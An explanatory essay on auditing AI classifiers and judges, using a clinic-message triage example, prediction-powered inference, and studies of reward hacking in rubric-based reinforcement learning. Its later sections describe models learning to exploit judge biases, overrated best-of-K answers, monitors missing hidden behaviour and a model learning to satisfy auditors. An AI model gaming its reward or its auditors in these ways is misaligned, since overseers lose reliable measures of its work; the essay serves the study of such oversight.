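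Weighting fails if some messages had no chance of selection. A rule that picks only messages at or below 0.60 never picks the message about the baby, so there is no label to weight. The service has to give every message some chance, even if it is only 1%. The estimate also depends heavily on a few labels. If people had happened to find two mistakes in the confident group instead of four, the estimated error rate would have been 10%, and with six it would have been 14%.

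The other remedy is for the service to label a separate random sample of all messages and use it only for measurement. This is simpler and harder to get wrong. In this example, 280 random labels would give about the same precision as the 280 weighted ones, but fewer would be on the uncertain messages that help most with training.

Weights that improve measurement don't always improve training. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) found that the bias towards selected examples can harm simple models such as linear regression but help neural networks, because it offsets their tendency to fit the training data too closely.

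### What 300 routine messages prove

To look for missed emergencies, a service can have nurses read a random sample of the messages that the classifier accepted as routine. Suppose they read 300 and find nothing urgent. If the true share of urgent messages is *p*, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.01.

The service can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the accepted messages are urgent. This upper bound is roughly three divided by the number of messages read.

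If the classifier accepted 10,000 messages, an upper bound of 1% still allows for about 100 missed emergencies. Even if 20 of the 10,000 messages were urgent, a sample of 300 would contain none of them about 55% of the time. If the nurses find one urgent message in the sample, the upper bound rises to about 1.6%, or 160 messages.

Stronger assurance takes more reading. To show that no more than 0.1% of the messages are urgent, nurses would have to read about 3,000 and find no urgent ones. They also have to recognise the emergencies they read. A nurse who doesn't know that "playing" can mean movement in the womb would pass the message as routine too.

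### Sampling more where the risk is higher

A service usually has some idea of where missed emergencies are likely. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 accepted messages are about problems that can be dangerous, such as headaches, and 5% of these are urgent. The other 9,000 are about matters such as opening hours, and only 0.1% are urgent. That makes 59 missed emergencies.

A random sample of 300 would contain about two of them. If nurses instead read 150 messages from each group, they would find about eight and could weight them as before to estimate the total. That estimate would typically be off by about 29 messages, compared with 44 for the random sample. A simple random sample would need nearly 700 messages to be as accurate, so sampling by topic more than halves the number of messages nurses must read.

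The drawback of sampling by topic is a weaker guarantee about the topics that seem safe. If nurses check 150 of the 9,000 messages in that group and find nothing urgent, the upper bound on the urgent share is 2%, or 180 emergencies. The message about the baby would be in this group, because the classifier filed it under child development. Sampling by topic is therefore efficient if the service is right about which topics are risky, but it still needs a reasonable sample from the others.

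Other methods search for mistakes that a classifier makes with high confidence. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* uses a program that adjusts its search as a person reports which of its picks are errors. In *Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors*, Bennette, Dufek and colleagues (2021) look for predictions on which a classifier is probably overconfident, and found errors more often than the stated confidence implied. These searches can find examples to fix, but they can't show how common the mistakes are because they target the cases where mistakes are most likely.

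### Correcting many AI labels with a few human ones

A developer can have an AI rater label every output at little cost, but the rater's mistakes distort the totals. *Prediction-powered inference* uses a small random sample of human labels to measure the distortion and remove it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give this formula for an average:

corrected estimate = AI's average on the unlabelled cases − (AI's average − people's average) on the labelled cases.

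Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a chatbot's answers contain a false claim. An AI rater checks 100,000 answers and flags 8%. People check a separate random sample of 500 and find false claims in 60 of them (12%), while the AI flags 45 of the same 500 (9%). The AI's figure is three percentage points too low on this sample, so the corrected estimate is 8 + 3 = 11%.

The margin of error for a 95% interval is

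1.96 × √(variance of the AI's errors / n + variance of the AI's labels / N),

where *n* is the number of human labels and *N* the number of answers that only the AI checked. If the AI missed 25 of the 60 answers with false claims and wrongly flagged ten others, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Estimate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels only | 8% | ±0.2 points |
| 500 human labels only | 12% | ±2.8 points |
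| Both, with the correction | 11% | ±2.3 points |

The AI-only figure has by far the smallest margin of error, but that margin accounts only for chance in which cases were sampled, not for the AI's mistakes. Using human labels alone, the developer would need about 760 to match the corrected figure's margin.

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, tested the method on machine translation, using it to measure how much better one system was than another. The 95% intervals based only on an AI judge's scores contained the true difference about 30% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals from human scores alone. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), uncorrected intervals never contained the true value when the judge was strongly biased.

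A refinement multiplies the AI's labels by a weight that depends on how informative they are. This reduces the number of human labels needed by a share roughly equal to the square of the correlation between the human and AI labels. In the chatbot example, the correlation is 0.64, so the reduction is about 41%, and 500 human labels give an estimate as precise as about 840 would without the AI's labels. If the AI's labels are useless, the best weight is zero and the estimate uses only the human labels. Gao and colleagues caution that with few human labels, the standard test can produce too many false positives. They recommend a permutation test, which compares the result with those obtained by randomly changing signs in the data.

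The saving is limited for the newest models. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that, for right-or-wrong scores, no such correction can save more than half of the human labels if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. A weaker judge often marks a right answer wrong because its own answer differs, so its verdicts give limited information about the better model. In the paper's experiments, savings were larger only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

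A judge's scores still need correction even when it usually agrees with people. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that agrees with the true scores 90% of the time can still put a model's average score up to ten points too high or too low. Leading models often differ by only a few points, so a bias of that size can rank them in the wrong order.

The human labels can be spread unevenly. In *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026) sample more of them where the AI's predictions leave the most uncertainty, then reweight the results to keep the estimate unbiased. This combines the correction with the inverse weights used for active learning.

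### When the cases change

The basic correction assumes that the labelled sample and the remaining cases come from the same source. That may stop being true within months if a new illness spreads or teenagers start using a new word for an infection. Imran and colleagues planned to collect more labels if accuracy dropped, but once people stop labelling, the service has no new test messages with which to detect a drop. The service therefore needs to keep auditing a small random sample of messages for as long as it runs.

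For a developer, a new version of the model under review can have the same effect as an outbreak. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained AI judges to pick the correct one of two answers to difficult mathematics problems. The training answers came from older models, which solved 17 to 26% of the problems. When the judges assessed answers from newer models, which solved 42 to 50%, their accuracy fell by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points in all nine combinations of judge and training method. Judges trained on the newer models' answers were 0.3 to 7.6 points more accurate on those newer answers. All these models are now old, but the pattern is a reason to retest a judge whenever the model it judges changes.

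A service can detect some changes without any labels by tracking how many messages contain unfamiliar words, how the messages divide among categories, and how often the classifier defers. None of these would reveal a familiar word with a new meaning, such as "playing", so the service also has to track the mistakes found in the random audit.

Suppose nurses check 100 random accepted messages a week and usually find that the classifier has miscategorized about 5%. The service could recalibrate whenever they find 11 or more mistakes. If the error rate hasn't changed, that happens by chance in about one week in 87. The check detects a rise to 15% in about 90% of weeks, but it detects a rise to 10% in only about 42%. A new illness that affects one accepted message in 200 would appear in the sample in fewer than 40% of weeks, and one such message wouldn't by itself trigger recalibration.

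A service should collect new labels without waiting for the audit when the health ministry reports an outbreak, the service expands into a new region or the model is updated. It should do the same when a clinic reports that a woman arrived too late after receiving a stock reply.

The service can use new labels to recalibrate the classifier or to retrain it. To recalibrate, it works out how often the classifier is now right when its confidence is 0.96, and it may then raise its threshold. But if the classifier is still right on most messages at 0.96, the message about the baby will still get a stock reply. Only retraining on messages that use "playing" in this way would correct that mistake.

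### Training against the judge

The analogy between triage and AI oversight is weakest where the cases can adapt to the model that judges them. People who text a clinic seldom benefit from being misclassified. A woman might exaggerate her symptoms to get a faster answer, but her message would then go to a nurse, who could see the mistake. Training against a reward model, by contrast, favours the answers that the reward model overrates. If it confidently gives those answers high scores, no person reviews them.

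*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise.

Training raises the score in whatever way is easiest. If adding a tidy summary raises the bias term more easily than fixing a factual error raises quality, the model learns to add summaries.

Even errors that average zero become a problem when training selects for high scores. Suppose a judge's errors have a typical size of one point. On a single random answer, the expected error is zero. If the developer generates *K* answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the winner is likely to be one that the judge overrated. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, proved that if very large errors are rare, the expected overrating is at most

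√(2 × ln K)

points in this example. The limit is about 2.4 points for 16 answers and 3.7 for 1,000. A random audit of all the answers could find an average error near zero while the winning answers were badly overrated.

Training also changes which answers the model writes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that a trained model may produce answers that were rare or absent in the reward model's data. Accuracy on the old answers therefore doesn't guarantee accuracy on the new ones.

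### How far the scores diverge

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Rubric Dropout* by training a small language model to answer medical questions. A cheap AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 training steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also scored the model's answers to a separate set of health questions. The training never used the stronger judge's scores.

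The training judge's and the stronger judge's scores both rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's kept climbing to 72%. In a similar experiment on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. The stronger judge makes mistakes too, but a constant bias in either judge couldn't make one score fall while the other rose.

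The researchers reduced the damage by leaving out a random 30 to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that the model couldn't rely on earning points from the same ones. On the science questions, this raised the average score that the stronger judge gave late in training from 50.4% to as much as 57.4%, but the score still fell by more than 16 points from its peak.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, examined the criteria that a training judge newly credited a model with meeting. They counted a credit as wrong only if three leading models all rejected it. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of wrong credits rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. Often the criterion asked for two things and the judge accepted an answer with only one.

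A check before training would have made the problem look much smaller. GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about 10% of all criteria on the untrained model's medical answers. The 65% covers only new credits, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but new credits are what training rewards.

With a stronger training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, wrong credits stayed between 15 and 28%, with no upward trend, which is good evidence that better judges help. But even with this judge, the criteria did not fully capture answer quality. Leading models that scored answers against the criteria preferred the trained model, while those that judged overall quality without the criteria preferred the untrained one. After training, answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise.

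### Whether uncertainty exposes the overrated answers

Deferral would still work if a reward model were uncertain about the answers it overrates. Xu and colleagues sent uncertain comparisons to DeepSeek-R1 during training, and they suggest also sending the most uncertain ones to people and adding their labels to the reward model's data. This would help with unfamiliar answers, provided the reward model is more uncertain about them.

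An ordinary reward model gives only a score. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) argues that training therefore gives every score equal weight, and proposes giving less weight to scores with high calibrated uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that a similar method cut reward hacking by 93.6% in grid worlds, simple simulations in which a program moves between squares. That result is encouraging, but written language offers far more ways to mislead a reward model than a grid world does.

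Uncertainty can't reveal errors that all the judges share. Suppose five reward models score an answer at 8.1, 8.0, 8.2, 7.9 and 7.9. The answer may deserve about 8, or it may contain a fluent falsehood and deserve only 5. The scores, and therefore the disagreement among them, are the same in both cases. Afrin and Shihab proved that judges' scores alone can't reveal a shared error, so the developer needs an outside check or some further assumption. They also cite a 2022 study in which the estimated uncertainty of language reward models was only weakly related to their actual errors.

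The outside check has its own errors, which can look exactly like errors the judges share. Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend two different kinds of check, such as a program that verifies answers exactly and a judge that had no part in training.

Deferral during training can concentrate the remaining mistakes in the cases nobody checks. Suppose a reward model overrates 100 answers and is uncertain about 80 of them. A stronger judge corrects those 80, so they no longer earn a high reward. The 20 it was confident about still do, and training makes answers like them more common. By the next round, the reward model may be confident about a larger share of the answers it overrates.

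*RewardUQ* defines a useful measure of this danger, the share of comparisons in which a reward model is confident and wrong. The measure counts a preference as confident when the plausible ranges of the two answers' scores don't overlap. If one answer's range is 6 to 7 and the other's is 3 to 4, the reward model counts as confidently preferring the first. A developer could track this share during training, but only with reliable labels on new answers.

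A model may also behave differently on some tasks without any outward sign, and monitors may miss this. Random audits don't depend on such signs, but further training quickly makes their results out of date. A clean sample of 300 answers from before training is no evidence about the answers the model writes afterwards. Corrections to AI ratings have the same weakness. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes one that stays accurate when the mix of answers changes, as long as an assumption about the judge holds. Such corrections usually assume that the judge's error rates on good and bad answers stay the same, but training against the judge can change those rates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that its diagnostic checks can miss the bias that results when later answers differ from the calibration set.

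Developers therefore need new human labels throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues found an easily computed signal that could help them decide when to collect those labels. They measured how likely the model was, without seeing the criteria, to write the answers it writes when it sees them. With the weak training judge, this measure stopped improving midway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in scores from the three leading models, while the training judge's own score was still rising at the end. A developer could use the signal to decide when to pause training and have people check a fresh random sample, plus extra cases from the answers that the reward model scores highest and most confidently. The developer should keep those labels out of the reward, since a model trained on them could learn to satisfy the auditors as well.
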